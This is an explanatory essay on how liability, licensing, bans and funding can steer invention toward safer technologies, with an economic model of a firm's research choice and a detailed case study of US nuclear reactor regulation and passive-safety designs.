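# How oversight steers technology toward safer designs, and where it fails

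## What it means for oversight to steer technology

Oversight of technology consists of the rules, licences, inspections, liability and funding conditions that bodies outside a developer use to constrain what it builds or uses. Regulators impose many of these constraints, but courts, legislatures, treaty bodies and research funding agencies impose some too. Public debate about oversight is mostly about whether it holds back invention and whether it keeps people safe, but oversight can also affect what inventors work on. A rule that forbids a design, or makes it costly to sell, gives them a reason to try a different one.

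Oversight can steer technology toward safety only when there is a choice among designs or lines of research that serve a similar purpose. For example, electricity can come from coal or sunlight, and more than one chemical can cool a refrigerator. The safer option is the one with the lower expected harm, meaning the likelihood of harm weighted by its severity. Oversight steers technology when it shifts inventive effort toward the safer option from where that effort would otherwise have gone.

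### Rate, direction and safety in use

Economists distinguish the rate of innovation, or how much people invent, from its direction, or what kinds of things they invent. The common complaint that regulation slows innovation is about rate, and there is decent evidence for it in some cases. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, cite the American drug industry, where the number of new chemical compounds reaching the market per dollar of research fell about sixfold between 1960–61 and 1967–70. The United States had tightened drug regulation in 1962. The British figure fell threefold over the same years, so American law can't be the whole explanation, but a 1978 comparison of the two countries concluded that the tighter regulation contributed. These figures don't measure direction, because they would be the same whether the drugs that failed to appear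 were the dangerous ones, the best ones or a random sample.

Making existing products safer is also different from steering technology. An inspector who grounds a badly maintained aircraft prevents deaths without anyone inventing anything. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a survey of how injury lawsuits affect invention, distinguishes liability's short-term effect on users' safety from its further effect on the rate and direction of technological change.

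A rule can change the direction of invention without making technology safer. *Regulation and Innovation*, a 2025 review of the empirical literature by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, finds that regulation hinders invention in some settings and spurs it in others. The review also repeats an earlier distinction between compliance innovation, in which firms invent something to meet a broad requirement, and circumventive innovation, in which they invent a way around a narrow one. Neither guarantees a safer result. A firm can comply with the letter of a rule by replacing the regulated hazard with another that the rule does not cover, a problem called risk substitution.

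To show that oversight changed the direction of invention, the evidence has to show a larger share of research money, patents, prototypes or licence applications going to the safer design and a smaller share to the dangerous one. Patent counts alone are not enough, because a general slowdown also reduces patents on the dangerous design, and a general rise in patenting also increases patents on the safer one. The shift has to come after the rule and be larger than in a similar field that the rule did not reach. Records of why engineers and managers changed course also help. Somebody also has to check that the favoured design really was safer when all its hazards are counted.

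The comparison field matters because invention can shift toward safety without any push from regulators. Clancy, in *When technology goes bad*, reviews economic models in which people care less about additional goods and more about staying alive as they grow richer, so research shifts toward medicine and protection. Drugs and medical devices have gone from around 2% of US patents to over 10%. The cost of complying with major US social regulations also rose, from almost nothing in 1970 to about $1 trillion in 2018. Because richer societies want both more safety research and more safety rules, it is hard to tell how much of the shift regulation caused.

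The direction a market takes on its own is not a neutral baseline either. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) combines a model with estimates from industrial automation, health care and energy, and finds suggestive evidence that markets get the mix of technologies substantially wrong.

### From differential technological development to risk-sensitive innovation

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, named the general strategy "differential technological development". It means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom proposed it because he was pessimistic about bans. He argued that in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially attractive technology, at least if it needs no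 rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could end humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, and so try to have vaccines and sensors ready before biological weapons spread.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition can raise the cost of a design until nobody builds it, and he thinks it plausible that this happened to certain kinds of nuclear technology without any law against them.

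Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for research policy. In *Differential technology development*, they asked governments and funders to consider how technologies across a portfolio affect one another's risks. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), changed the name but kept the advice to delay or halt technologies that add risk and to advance protective technologies and low-risk substitutes first.

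In a summary of the work, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies by how they operate. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, a defensive technology protects against it without changing it, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg, one of the group's five members, gives examples in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. He classes carbon capture on a power station as a safety technology, clean energy as a substitute, and seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies, though these last two could equally be called modifications of the car. Substitutes best fit the claim that oversight steers technology toward safer designs, because a good substitute is itself the safer design.

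The strategy requires people to identify risky technologies in advance and then change when technologies arrive. Sandbrink et al. judge that both are sometimes possible. Even if every feasible technology eventually arrives, the order isn't fixed. Nielsen worries mainly about identifying the risky ones. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles thought it would make an American first strike more likely, although such a shield sounds defensive. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth accelerating included surveillance and superintelligence, the latter partly because it would help control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now include superintelligence.

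This objection is much weaker when the choice is between two designs of a familiar product. Nielsen himself counts flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear cases. Sandberg suggests that risks are easier to anticipate when they follow from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects.

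### Four levers

Prior approval means that a product or experiment may not go ahead until a regulator accepts it. It applies before any harm occurs, but it is blunt because the regulator can only say yes or no. Much depends on how the regulator treats doubtful cases. Immordino and colleagues distinguish a lenient system, which allows whatever tests have not shown to be harmful, from a strict one, which allows only what tests have shown to be beneficial. Under the strict system, a firm with a safe design that is hard to prove safe is refused approval, as is a firm with a dangerous design.

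Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It requires no prior approval, and the amount a firm owes can vary with the damage, so a firm choosing among designs has a reason to prefer the one that will hurt fewer people. Immordino and colleagues call this effect on what firms do with their discoveries marginal deterrence. They contrast it with average deterrence, which lowers the rate of innovation by discouraging research as a whole. A firm deciding whether to start a project does not yet know whether the result will be harmful, so the risk of penalties also discourages projects that would have turned out well. Most real policies involve some of both kinds of deterrence.

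A regulator can also impose lighter duties on safer designs. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices into three classes by the risk to patients. Class I devices typically need no approval before sale. The maker of a Class II device typically has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one the agency has already approved, while Class III devices need a full application, usually with clinical trials. A manufacturer saves time and money if it can make a design safe enough for a lower class. But the Class II test favors designs that resemble older devices, and these are not necessarily safer.

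Bans and funding conditions are the bluntest of the four. A ban rules out a line of technology, whereas a funding condition withdraws one funder's money. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders carried on, some state governments added their own money to keep researchers from leaving, and the field survived. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons was more successful. It was adopted before any army had used them in battle, although weapons that only dazzle people may be a partial way around it. Sandberg, who collects these cases, knows of no ban that worked completely, but finds that bans can work when the equipment is large and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body makes the decision. He thinks human cloning bans held because there was so little demand.

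Governments can steer technology by funding research as well as by penalizing harmful designs. Clancy describes a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which fossil fuels start out ahead of renewable energy. Researchers improve the technology that has more buyers, so fossil fuels get better and the gap widens. This is a form of lock-in, where an early lead makes a technology hard to abandon even if a rival would have been better. In the model, a carbon tax combined with research subsidies can reverse this, and the government may be able to withdraw both once renewables have overtaken fossil fuels. Delay makes the switch more expensive. If no good substitute exists, even the best available policy involves a permanent loss of growth.

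### A model of the firm's choice

Galasso and Luo set out a small model of when liability should change the direction of research. A firm sells a product that uses an old technology, O, and is considering research on a new one, N. Each technology has an expected profit, b, and a probability r that the product will injure someone, both between 0 and 1. H is the expected cost to the firm if an injury occurs. It combines the chance of a lawsuit with what the suit would cost, and it stays above zero even for a fully insured firm, because lawsuits use up staff time and damage reputations. Expected profit after liability is then:

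    profit = b − rH

The firm chooses how much effort, x, to put into N. In this model x is also the probability that the research succeeds, and it costs x²/2, so each additional bit of effort costs more than the last. With probability x the firm ends up selling N, and otherwise it goes on selling O. Its expected payoff is:

    x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2

A little more effort brings in the difference between the two profits and costs x. The firm does best where gain and cost are equal:

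    x* = bN − bO + (rO − rN)H

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the firm does no research on N at all.

The payoff gap, bN − bO, is how much more a developer expects to earn from the new technology (N) than from the old one (O), before any liability or regulatory cost. The other term is the safety advantage of the new technology multiplied by the cost of an injury (H). A higher H raises effort when N is safer than O and lowers it when N is riskier. In this model, the popular view that liability chills innovation therefore holds only when the new technology is riskier.

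Suppose the old technology has a profit of 0.5 and an injury probability of 0.2, and the firm might pursue any one of three new technologies. The last three columns give the formula's value at different levels of H.

| New technology | b | r | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, slightly less profitable | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Riskier, slightly more profitable | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
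| Riskier, far more profitable | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Without liability (H = 0), the safer option is not worth pursuing because it earns slightly less than the firm's existing product. At H = 1, the safer option is worth pursuing and the modestly profitable risky option is not. If one firm has the safer idea and another has the risky one, their combined effort is 0.10 in both cases. A count of inventions would therefore show no change, even though all the effort had shifted from the risky option to the safer one. At H = 0.5, combined effort is only 0.025, so a study comparing that point with H = 0 would report that liability had eliminated three quarters of innovation.

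The far more profitable risky technology loses the same 0.20 as the modestly profitable one, because its injury probability is the same, but its payoff starts so high that the firm still pursues it. The firm gives up a riskier technology when H reaches the payoff gap divided by the increase in injury probability, which is 0.5 for the modest option and 2 for the lucrative one. Steering weakens as the payoff gap grows, and it works best on what Galasso and Luo call technologies "at the margin", where the gain in profit is small.

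It also matters whether the firm pays for injuries caused by the old product. If a law shields products already on sale and applies H = 1 only to new ones, the safer option comes out at 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.10, and the firm keeps the more dangerous product. An approval process for new designs alone has a similar effect, because its cost reduces the profit of N but not of O. Lighter duties for safer designs are one way to fix this.

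Some evidence supports the encouraging half of the model. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study of large US manufacturers, in which Viscusi and Moore found that higher expected liability costs went with more research spending, except where those costs were very high. The link was mainly in product research, as one would expect if firms were designing out hazards. Galasso and Luo's own patent studies of medical devices and implants also find that the effect depends on the setting. Still, the 1993 result is a correlation, and research spending measures the rate of innovation rather than its direction.

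### What the model leaves out

Oversight has not necessarily failed when a firm persists with a risky but lucrative technology. If H matched the full harm to the people injured, the firm would persist only if the extra profit outweighed the harm from the extra injuries. But H will often be too low, because courts can't take more from a firm than it has, and some harms are too diffuse, too delayed or too large for any court to price. Suppose that an injury costs 5 and the firm can pay only 1. If the firm with the lucrative risky idea faced the full amount, it would get 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and drop the idea. If it faces only 1, it goes ahead. Insurers might fill some of the gap, but Galasso and Luo point out that they may lack the accident data needed to set premiums for early AI products.

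Immordino and colleagues model how a cap on fines affects a regulator's choice between penalties and prior approval. With unlimited fines, penalties always beat prior approval in their model, because the regulator can leave acceptable actions unpunished and make the rest unprofitable. With a cap, the most harmful actions become the hardest to deter, since they are also the most profitable and a firm may risk the maximum fine. The best policy is then no intervention when harm is very unlikely, penalties or lenient approval when its likelihood is in the middle range, and strict approval when it is likely.

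Galasso and Luo's firm also has no rivals, so it keeps earning its old profit if it turns down the new technology. Suppose instead that a competitor will launch the modestly profitable risky product and take the whole market. Turning the product down then earns the firm nothing, so at H = 1 it compares 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with zero, and a project that liability had ruled out becomes worthwhile again. The safer option would be worth more, at 0.40, but only if customers would accept it in place of the rival's product.

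Models of technology races suggest that penalties still help when developers compete, within limits. In the simulations in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, sanctions that slow down unsafe developers generally reduce unsafe behaviour, even when the sanctions are not very efficient. Where the risk is low, however, highly efficient sanctions can do harm by suppressing fast development that would have benefited everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines rival states, which may deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. This case is harder because domestic courts cannot make a foreign government pay for the harm it causes.

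The formula also assumes that r is known. For a new technology it usually isn't, and someone has to spend resources to find it out. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. This represents the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. In a winner-takes-all market, each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because diverting resources from development weakens its position in the race. The total amount of investigation can still rise, since more firms are investigating.

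Their more troubling result is that a firm may have no incentive to investigate whether its product is harmful. Suppose that fines, bans and the regulator's budget are all set so that the regulator makes efficient decisions after launch. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, and evidence of harm would only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the unexamined product. The firm could escape the ban by publishing what it knows, but the fine would then take its entire profit. The firm gains nothing by investigating in either case. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government has to accept some worse decisions by its regulator to get firms to investigate, for example by allowing bans without proof where the expected harm is small, or by limiting fines where it is large. They have in mind products such as asbestos,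 which manufacturers cannot easily change once the harm comes to light. A firm that could redesign its product would have more to gain from finding out early.

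## Nuclear power: how one reactor type won and licensing kept it in place

In the 1950s, engineers designing nuclear power plants had several kinds of reactor to choose from. Within about twenty years one family, the light-water reactor, had taken most of the market. It now accounts for about 90% of the world's nuclear capacity (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*). Safety regulators had little to do with that early success. They mattered more once American licensing rules had developed around light-water plants and anyone with a different design had to ask for exceptions.

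### How the reactors differ

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Slow neutrons split atoms much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Reactors also need a coolant to carry away the heat.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched to contain more than the natural share of the kind of uranium that splits easily. The water is also under high pressure, and if a pipe breaks it can escape as steam. The chain reaction then stops, because nothing is left to slow the neutrons, but the fuel goes on producing heat from radioactive decay and can melt. A loss of coolant led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania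 in March 1979. Because of this risk, light-water plants have emergency cooling systems and a massive concrete containment building.

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. It usually has hot water under pressure too, and in the common Canadian design the reaction speeds up slightly if the coolant boils. Gas-cooled reactors blow carbon dioxide or helium through a core that uses graphite as the moderator. Gas can't boil away, and a large mass of graphite warms slowly, which gives operators more time to respond to a fault. But gas carries heat less well than water, and hot graphite reacts with air.

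The combination of materials matters as much as the materials themselves. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl used graphite as its moderator and ordinary water as its coolant. When the water turned to steam, the graphite kept slowing neutrons while there was less water to absorb them, so the reaction sped up out of control.

### A head start from submarines

The US Navy gave the light-water reactor its lead. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor could be small enough for a submarine, and naval engineers already knew how to run water systems. *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, from What is Nuclear, describes how Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval program, built a full-scale prototype for the submarine Nautilus without first trying a cheaper pilot model. Some of the engineers who worked on the submarine reactor had just left a cancelled project for a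 gas-cooled power reactor.

Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses this history to illustrate lock-in among technologies that get better or cheaper as more people adopt them. Cowan argues that light water reactors dominate largely because the Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily.

Suppliers and exports then widened the light-water reactor's lead. Berthélemy (2012) recounts in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies* that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, had passed most of its intellectual property to Westinghouse and General Electric by the early 1960s. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea imported American technology and adapted it into national designs, but Britain did not follow this pattern. Poberejsky and Gex add that the US government subsidized light-water plants at home and in Europe.

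The outcome was not obvious beforehand. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes many parallel efforts to demonstrate new reactor types in the 1950s and 1960s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate at first. It also accepts Cowan's view that the decisive reasons for the outcome were largely not technological.

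The dates make it unlikely that safety regulation selected the light-water reactor. Berthélemy puts the move toward standardized light-water designs in the late 1960s. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, uses licensing records to measure the burden of American nuclear regulation and finds that it began to climb steeply around 1970. By then the Navy had already made the main choice, as a customer that needed a reactor to power a submarine.

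### Did a safer reactor lose?

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. Cowan is more careful, writing that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". A reactor can be inferior because it costs more or wastes fuel, without being more likely to hurt anyone.

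The stronger claim, that light water beat safer designs, has some support. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) lists advantages among the newer alternatives. Some run at close to atmospheric pressure, so a leak has less force behind it. Some have fuel that fails only at much higher temperatures, and many rely on gravity or natural circulation for cooling, so they don't need pumps. The same chapter also describes hazards that light-water plants don't have. Liquid sodium reacts with both air and water, and past sodium-cooled reactors often leaked and caught fire. Molten salt can corrode the pipes or freeze in them. Most of these alternatives were also designed later than the ones light water beat in the 1960s, so their merits can't show that the market rejected something safer then.

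Reactor types are hard to compare fairly because operators have had decades of practice with light-water plants. Benson counts the event reports that operators must file when, for example, a reactor shuts down unexpectedly or a safety system fails. Operators filed 97% fewer of them for the typical American reactor in 2020 than in 1984. Reports also tend to rise and fall together among reactors of closely similar design, which Benson takes as a sign that what operators learn is fairly specific to the design. If so, wider use of a design improves its safety as well as its cost. A gas-cooled or heavy-water fleet of the same size might have improved as much, or more, but nobody built one in the United States.

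Cowan's evidence therefore supports the claim that one reactor type won because of its head start. It doesn't establish that the rival designs were safer, and at least one of them, the Chernobyl design, was considerably less safe.

### Rules written around water

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. It has two main sets of rules for licensing power reactors. Under Part 50, the older set, a company first gets a construction permit, which requires only a general description of the reactor, and then applies for an operating license while it builds. The company can start building early, but the NRC may demand expensive changes when the plant is nearly complete.

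The NRC added Part 52 in the late 1980s to reduce that risk. It lets a company apply for a single license to build and operate a reactor, and lets a manufacturer get a design certified once and use the approval at every site. But certification tends to freeze the design early. The first two reactors built under Part 52 licenses, at Vogtle in Georgia, turned out to need significant design changes during construction, which contributed to long delays.

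Both sets of rules contain detailed requirements for light-water plants. The rules on emergency core cooling, for example, came out of hearings that the Atomic Energy Commission opened in 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, on whether the emergency systems would work. The hearings ran for eighteen months and produced 20,000 pages of testimony. The new criteria applied even to reactors that already had licenses, which was rare for a major requirement. They addressed a real concern about water-cooled reactors, but a company that wants to cool its core with helium has to guard against different accidents and show in other ways that its design is safe.

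The NRC knew that it was narrowing the range of reactor designs when it wrote Part 52. *Technology-neutral licensing of advanced reactors (2020)*, by a lawyer and a member of the NRC's staff, traces the history of the framework. The lawyer's firm, Hogan Lovells, summarizes it in *New Study Helps Explain LWR Focus of US Regulatory Framework*. At several points the drafters favored standardized, improved light-water plants over a process that would also suit small reactors and other coolants. The NRC acknowledged that the testing involved might cost too much for advanced designs. Standardization had some merit, though. Benson finds that a few groups of standardized plants needed fewer amendments to their safety reports than other plants of their time, although there are too few of them to prove much.

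An applicant with another design can ask for exemptions from rules that don't fit it. The Breakthrough Institute, a group that favors nuclear power, says in *Making Part 53 Work for Advanced Reactors* that developers of salt-cooled and gas-cooled reactors may need dozens of exemptions. McMurray and Gilbert (2020), writing for the advocacy group ClearPath, argue that the uncertainty can make the cost too high for new designers. They also argue that a regulator that works by exemption is less able to assure the public that a reactor is safe.

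Licensing is expensive even before any exemptions. The National Academies put the NRC's fees for a license to operate at many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's tests, analyses and paperwork at many hundreds of millions. A company may spend all this money and then have the NRC find a feature unacceptable. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), another advocacy group, notes that reviews of even a familiar design, the large light-water reactor, often took five years or more.

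A new light-water design faces most of these costs too, but it can draw on existing tests and on rules that already fit. The cost per plant also depends on the number of orders. If preparation costs $500 million, it adds $50 million to the cost of each plant when a manufacturer sells ten identical ones, but the full $500 million when it sells only one. In the example based on Galasso and Luo's model, effort on the safer option was 0.10 at the highest level of liability, and an approval cost of 0.10 would be enough to reduce it to zero.

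The failure of the best-known recent application is weaker evidence against the rules than it first appears. Oklo, a California company, submitted the first American application to build and operate an advanced reactor that does not use light water. It thought the industry's recommended method of risk analysis was needlessly complicated for a very small reactor, so it made a simpler safety case. The NRC was willing to consider this, but ended the review because Oklo had not adequately answered its requests for information. Oklo was free to apply again. The National Academies judge that the NRC has shown reasonable flexibility toward unfamiliar reactors. They also report that owners of existing plants want stable requirements and are wary of sweeping changes, so the companies with the most experience of the rules have little reason to press for new ones.

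Licensing probably added less to light water's existing lead than its critics suggest. French and Japanese utilities, which did not need NRC licenses, also built mostly light-water plants. American utilities stopped ordering reactors of any kind around the end of the 1970s, so for decades few customers would have bought an alternative even under more favorable rules. But the rules did nothing to help other designs compete. The NRC began looking at how to license advanced reactors in 1979, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Rightsizing Regulation To Usher In Next-Generation Nuclear*, but Congress did not order a framework meant to suit any design, now called Part 53, until 2019.

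### Inspections, closures and patents

Berthélemy offers the most direct evidence on how oversight affected nuclear invention. His study covers 7,999 patent applications for conventional reactors in twelve OECD countries between 1974 and 2008, and counts each invention once, at its first filing. Annual applications fell from 371 in 1984 to 82 in 2005.

He uses Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts. In outline, the model is:

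    log(expected patents) = a·log(1 + inspections)
                          + b·log(1 + forced closures)
                          + c·log(1 + cancelled capacity)
                          + other factors + country effect + year effect

Inspections and forced closures are yearly averages per reactor, and cancelled capacity is in megawatts. The other factors include public research spending, construction at home and abroad, GDP and the stock of earlier patents. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as Germany consistently patenting more than Spain. The year effect removes changes that affected every country at once. The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. The second column uses a different statistical model for counts, and the third gives more weight to patents that later patents cite.

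| Factor | Main model | Alternative count model | Weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 0.463 (0.182) | 0.594 (0.167) | −0.253 (0.153) |
| Forced closures | −0.612 (0.149) | −0.106 (0.368) | −0.341 (0.240) |
| Cancelled capacity | −0.056 (0.019) | −0.041 (0.016) | −0.042 (0.023) |
| Public research spending | 0.072 (0.030) | 0.052 (0.022) | 0.125 (0.025) |
| Construction at home | 0.059 (0.012) | 0.036 (0.013) | 0.078 (0.014) |

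In the main model, going from one inspection per reactor each year to two goes with about 21% more expected patents. Going from no forced closures to one for every ten reactors goes with about 6% fewer. Cancelling 1,000 megawatts, roughly one large reactor, goes with about 32% fewer, but this figure needs some caution because the formula puts most of the effect in the step from zero to any cancellation. Cancelling just 100 megawatts goes with 23% fewer patents.

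The link with inspections remains in the alternative model, but it is harder to interpret. Berthélemy counts the times a plant shut down for an inspection, and operators often use these shutdowns to refuel and do maintenance. A country with more of them may have a stricter regulator or just a different maintenance schedule. It is also unclear whether inspections are linked to valuable patents. The citation-weighted coefficient is −0.253 in the main results but +0.251 in a check that changes only how foreign construction is counted, so one of the signs is probably a misprint.

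The result for forced closures is less certain, because it is large in the main model but indistinguishable from zero in the alternative one. Berthélemy doesn't conclude that strict regulators stifle invention. A plant that breaks safety rules may belong to an operator that is short of money and therefore does less research. The operator may also move staff from research to compliance.

Cancellations have the most obvious confounder, the weakening market for nuclear plants. Berthélemy treats cancellations as a sign of political decisions after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But of the 51 plants that companies began and then abandoned, 41 were in the United States, where demand forecasts were falling and construction costs had gone far over budget. His model controls for new construction, but not for utilities' demand forecasts or the rising cost of plants. Inventors who saw the market shrinking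 would have had reason to stop inventing regardless of what politicians did.

All these results are about the rate of invention. Berthélemy counts all reactor patents together, whether they make a plant safer or cheaper to run, and suggests searching patent abstracts for keywords to separate the two. He doesn't split patents by reactor type either, so a 21% rise could consist entirely of better fuel rods for light-water plants. He also finds that a 10% larger stock of past patents goes with about 4% more new ones, which fits Cowan's story. But this first-mover advantage is between countries, not reactor types.

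### Invention lost after Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex estimate how much invention the Three Mile Island accident prevented. They compare patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of patents in other branches of nuclear physics. They choose the weights so that the average tracks the real patent count before the accident. By 2020, the real total was 156 patents and the synthetic total was 495. They value the roughly 340 missing patents at about $3 billion.

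This estimate is a poor guide to lost reactor invention. The patent category that Poberejsky and Gex study covers things like batteries that run on radioactive isotopes, while reactors and nuclear power plants have their own categories. Reactor patents are part of the comparison group, so a fall in reactor invention would make the estimated loss smaller. Patents for radiation protection and decontamination are also in that group, but they nearly tripled around the time of the accident, which would make the loss look larger if they carry any weight in the average.

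The timing is also odd. Patents in this field fell from about 250 a year worldwide to around 30 in 1980. Patent offices usually take more than a year to grant a patent, so if these are dates of issue, inventors had applied for many of the 1980 patents before the accident.

The growth in radiation-protection patents is the closest thing to a change of direction in these studies. Inventors apparently began working on a hazard that the public had suddenly noticed. But shielding and decontamination protect people from radiation without making a reactor less likely to fail. They are defensive technologies in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, not safer substitutes. Poberejsky and Gex attribute the increase partly to public fear, so regulation alone doesn't explain it.

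Sources also disagree about how much the accident changed the industry. The NRC and its predecessor issued 23 construction permits in 1974, but after 1979 the NRC issued none until 2012. Poberejsky and Gex call this a de facto moratorium and blame an extreme regulatory response. Benson's history attributes the gap to utilities' decisions instead. The pause in licensing ended in February 1980, and no applicant in his records was ever refused. Applications failed only because utilities withdrew them. By the 1980s interest rates were high, forecasts of electricity demand had fallen, and utilities could build coal plants instead, so nobody was proposing new reactors.

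Poberejsky and Gex accept that the industry was already in trouble, citing an estimate that 40% of cancellations came before the accident, but argue that things then got much worse. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident, while France, Japan and the Soviet Union went on building. The accident probably did further damage, but this comparison doesn't show how much of it came from new rules rather than from public fear or projects that were already losing money. Cuts in research funding may also have caused the fall in patents. American public spending on nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion by the late 1990s.

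### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

Benson also examines whether closer scrutiny made the plants safer, by comparing how many event reports each of 115 American reactors filed per month from 1984 to 2020. A reactor whose operating license took 1% longer to obtain filed about 0.4% fewer reports, after allowing for its age, its size, the builders' experience and state politics. In alternative tests, the estimate ranges from 0.27% to 0.51%. A 1971 court ruling forced regulators to study environmental effects more fully. The average review took 21 months before the ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that an increase of that size goes with 42% fewer reports.

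Benson doesn't claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. A slow review may mean that regulators looked harder, but it may also mean that the utility ran short of money or no longer needed the electricity soon, and so stopped pushing its application forward. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the reviews took longer because the owner suspended construction. Extra time might also help a plant independently of the regulator, for instance by giving staff longer to prepare. On the other hand, if badly built plants attract longer reviews and then perform worse, the data will understate the value of scrutiny. The reported events are rarely serious, so fewer reports don't necessarily mean a lower risk of a meltdown.

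The length of the construction-permit review made no difference to later event reports. Benson suspects this is because that review covers basic design, while the operating-license review deals more with procedures and limits for the particular plant. Objectors seldom changed designs at permit hearings. In a 1979 study that Benson cites, Linda Cohen found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four of major importance.

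If Benson is right, the long reviews did more to improve how operators ran light-water reactors than to change the reactors' design. But his method would miss the biggest design changes, because requirements such as the emergency cooling criteria applied to every reactor at once, leaving no plants without them for comparison.

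## Nuclear power: rules that make a safer reactor cheaper to license

American licensing rules favored the light-water reactor partly because regulators had written them for it. A regulator can also write rules that require less of less hazardous reactors, so that a company saves money by designing a safer plant. The NRC has done this most clearly in emergency planning. Engineers had started designing safer plants decades earlier, though, and regulation was only one of their reasons.

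### Cooling a reactor without pumps

In most older light-water plants, electric pumps have to keep cooling the fuel after the chain reaction stops, with diesel generators as backup if the plant loses outside power. At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, a tsunami flooded the generators, and three reactors melted down.

Passive safety means cooling the fuel by gravity, convection and stored pressure, without pumps or operators. The best-known example is the AP1000, a large light-water reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. If one of its main pipes breaks, water drains into the core from tanks above it, and compressed gas pushes in more from other tanks. Valves then release the reactor's remaining pressure in stages, until water can flow down from a much bigger tank inside the containment building. This water boils, and the steam condenses on the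 inside of a steel containment vessel and runs back toward the core. Water from a tank on the roof trickles down the outside of the vessel, and a natural draft of air carries the heat away. Some valves have to open, but they can do so on battery power or when power fails. Westinghouse designed the system to work for three days without operators, outside power or diesel generators, after which someone has to add water.

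Engineers compare designs by core-damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel will be badly damaged. They list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each would happen, and multiply by the chance that each safety system meant to stop it fails. Westinghouse's estimate for the AP1000 is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, compared with roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵ for older American plants. At those rates, 100 older reactors would have a core-damage accident about once every 200 years, and 100 AP1000s about once every 20,000 years.

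The size of that gap is much less certain than its direction. Westinghouse's figure leaves out earthquakes, which the company assessed by a separate method, and the few AP1000s in service have not run long enough to test it. Such estimates can also miss the accidents that actually happen. Large power stations have had five severe meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the estimated rate for older American plants. The comparison isn't quite fair, since it includes a Soviet design and a coast exposed to tsunamis. But a plant that can cool itself without electricity avoids the failure that destroyed the Fukushima reactors.

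### Why Westinghouse designed it, and what happened when utilities built it

Regulators encouraged passive safety without requiring it. The NRC (2023) recounts the history in the notice for its emergency-planning rule. Its 1986 policy statement on advanced reactors gave only a general framework for reviewing new designs. Work on the AP600, the AP1000's smaller predecessor, was just beginning then. In 2008, after it had certified the AP1000, the agency issued a more specific statement, which said it expected advanced reactors to have larger safety margins or to use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means".

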